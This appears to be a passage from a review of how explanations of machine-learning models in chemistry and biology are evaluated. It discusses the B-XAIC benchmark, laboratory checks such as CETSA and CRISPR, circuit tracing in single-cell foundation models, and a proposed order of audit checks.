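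Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, made the data more realistic by using 50,000 real molecules from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds. They used structural rules to define seven yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a molecule contains boron, a halogen, more than four rings, or an indole (a particular pair of fused rings). The hardest task is detecting any of 480 patterns called PAINS, which cause false positives in drug screens.

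They score explanations differently depending on whether the pattern is present. If it is present, the score is the AUROC for ranking its atoms above the rest. If it is absent, no atom should have special importance, so an explanation scores 1 if it contains no outliers and 0 otherwise. An outlier is a value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third. The table gives averages over the tasks for the most accurate network. The last row shows a hypothetical explainer that ignores the network and gives every atom the same importance.

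| Explainer | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Same value for every atom | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Integrated gradients find a pattern well when it is present, but they also single out some atoms in most molecules without it. A benchmark that used only positive examples would miss this. The last row shows why the two scores should stay separate. Its average is 0.75, higher than that of 11 of the 14 explainers that Proszewska and colleagues tested on atoms. They note that uniform scores do well when the pattern is absent and badly when it is present.

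To check that the network uses the intended patterns, they replaced the atoms in each pattern with carbon and kept the old labels. For boron, phosphorus and halogens, the F1 score fell from over 99% to below 1%, which is convincing. The fall for indole, from 99% to 9%, is weaker evidence because an indole's rings contain eight carbon atoms and one nitrogen, so the replacement changes only the nitrogen. The network evidently needs that nitrogen, but it may not use all eight carbons, which the key also counts as correct.

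For PAINS the score fell only from 94% to 40%, so the network still recognised roughly a quarter of the altered molecules. It may rely partly on atoms outside the patterns, or the carbon skeletons of some patterns may be enough for recognition. Proszewska and colleagues did not run this check on the two ring tasks, and they acknowledge they cannot guarantee that the network uses only the intended structures.

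B-XAIC has been called a "unit test", the software engineering term for a small check that a basic function works. An explainer that cannot find a boron atom that a network clearly depends on is not ready for harder problems. But passing the test is little evidence that an explainer can handle those problems. Each label in the benchmark needs an unambiguous rule, whereas a drug's toxicity may depend on several parts of the molecule, the dose and the patient's liver. Planted signals therefore give the clearest evidence about faithfulness, but they cannot show whether a model has learned real biology.

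### Matching the experiment to the claim

Laboratory experiments can provide evidence that is independent of the model, but each kind answers a narrow question. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should state whether an explanation concerns a statistical candidate, a molecule that carries the effect, or a mechanism with independent functional evidence. The choice of experiment depends on which of these the explanation concerns.

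| Claim | Experiment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The drug binds this protein in cells | CETSA or NanoBRET | Whether the binding treats the disease |
| This gene controls that gene or pathway | CRISPR perturbation | Whether the control is direct, and whether it occurs in other cell types |
| This DNA pattern switches a gene on | Reporter assay | Whether it does so in its normal place on the chromosome |

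CETSA heats cells and measures how much of a protein stays intact, since a protein often withstands more heat when a drug is bound to it. NanoBRET attaches a light-producing tag to the protein and detects whether the drug displaces a fluorescent molecule from it. CRISPR can disable or silence a chosen gene, and Perturb-seq combines this with measuring the expression of other genes in each cell. In a reporter assay, researchers attach a stretch of DNA to a gene whose product is easy to measure, then compare the normal sequence with one in which they have changed the pattern.

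A target-engagement assay could confirm that the active form of benazepril binds ACE, but not whether the rest of the path runs through aldosterone. To test that step, researchers could block aldosterone's action and see whether the drug still lowers blood pressure as much.

Besold and colleagues had three of Hakken's predictions tested in a laboratory. The system had produced about 1.5 million high-confidence hypotheses about genes involved in ageing, and biologists chose the three from a filtered list. The experiments confirmed an effect of TP53 on the gene BAMBI and a link between RAF1 and TNF, but found no effect of SOAT1 on STAT3.

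These are real discoveries, though the direction of RAF1's effect on TNF is uncertain. Hakken predicted that RAF1 lowers TNF, and TNF did rise after treatment with a RAF1 inhibitor. But there were signs that the treatment had activated RAF1, in which case RAF1 may raise TNF. The experiments also tested only the two ends of each path, and a prediction can be correct even if the intermediate steps in its explanation are wrong.

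### Coherent circuits and CRISPR data

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared explanations of Geneformer and scGPT with both catalogues and experiments. He used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature can be labelled with the catalogue terms, such as "DNA repair", over-represented among its genes.

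In the main experiment, he switched off 120 of Geneformer's features, one at a time, in 200 cells and recorded how the features in later layers changed. He drew an edge between two features if the average change was more than half a standard deviation and went in the same direction in over 70% of the cells. This produced 52,116 edges. Of the 31,176 edges with labels at both ends, 52.9% connect features that share at least one term from the Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome, TRRUST or the protein network STRING. Some chains of edges look like textbook biology, running from DNA damage to a halt in cell division.

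The 52.9% may be close to chance. If two features each had 60 terms drawn at random from 5,000, they would share at least one 51% of the time. Kendiukhov considers 52.9% far above chance because there are thousands of possible terms, but he chose starting features that had many annotations, and some pairs share more than 100 terms. The percentage also depended heavily on the autoencoder. It rose to 68.8% with an autoencoder trained on more tissues, and barely changed (68.5%) when he used that autoencoder on cells from other tissues.

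He then turned the circuits into predictions about genes by pairing the top ten genes of each starting feature with the top ten of each feature it affected. He compared the predictions with a CRISPR experiment that silenced 2,023 genes in K562 leukaemia cells. The circuits covered 599 of the silenced genes, which gave 282,250 pairs to test.

| Measure | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
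| Correct direction of change | 56.4% | 50% |
| Correlation between predicted and measured size | 0.038 | 0 |
| Silenced genes whose predicted targets responded unusually often (p < 0.05) | 36 of 599 | About 30 |

Even the 56.4% may overstate the result. In the main experiment, about 80% of the edges had the same sign. If 61% of the measured changes went in the direction that sign predicts, pairing edges with changes at random would also be correct about 56% of the time. Shuffling the measured changes among the pairs would show how much of the 6.4-point advantage over 50% comes from this imbalance.

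Kendiukhov concludes that the models encode which biological processes go together but not which gene controls which, much as he had from attention weights. The near-zero correlation supports this, but it may also result from converting connections between features into pairs of genes. The features group genes that are expressed together, so a connection between two features does not specify which gene regulates which. Kendiukhov adds that the experiment measured expression after the cells had settled, which can hide a gene's immediate effects.

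The circuits may still describe the models correctly. Kendiukhov found the edges by intervening in the networks, so the edges are direct evidence of how the networks compute, whatever happens in a cell. The CRISPR data contradict only the further claim that the same influences exist between genes. Someone who had seen only the shared terms and the DNA-damage chain could easily have believed that claim too.

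The tracing took less than 15 hours on Apple hardware, and the CRISPR data, from more than 640,000 cells, already existed. Most diseases and cell types have no comparable dataset, and producing one costs far more than running an explainer.

### An order for the checks

Because experiments are expensive, it makes sense to run cheaper checks first. Allemailem and colleagues propose an order for auditing an explanation in network pharmacology, the study of how drugs act on networks of molecules:

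1. Test whether the explanation is faithful to the model, and whether it stays stable when the researchers retrain the model, resample the data or slightly change the graph.
2. Test whether it depends on node degree, the amount of literature or the source of the data.
3. Compare it with outside databases after excluding the training records.
4. Name an experiment that could prove the proposed mechanism wrong, and match the strength of the claim to the evidence so far.

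If an explanation fails the first check, researchers should not test it further, because agreement with a database would not make up for the failure and an experiment would test something that the model did not use. If it fails the second, they should attach a warning and interpret the biology more cautiously. Allemailem and colleagues reject a single combined score because a good result on one check could hide a serious failure on another. They also separate agreement with a database from experimental evidence, and object to calling database agreement "validation".

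The order is sensible, but the proposal is untested and has no thresholds. If the rankings from two training runs have a correlation of 0.6, for example, one auditor might accept the explanation and another reject it. Allemailem and colleagues applied their criteria to publications on three systems, including the drug-repurposing model TxGNN and the path-finder MINERVA. None of the three publications reported everything on the checklist, though all of them predate it. The reviewers did not rerun any of the models.

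One proposal is to measure how often independent assessors reach the same verdict on an explanation, and then whether experiments support highly rated explanations more often than poorly rated ones. The most demanding test would compare experiments that researchers choose with the help of explanations against experiments they choose from predictions alone, to see which identify mechanisms more efficiently.
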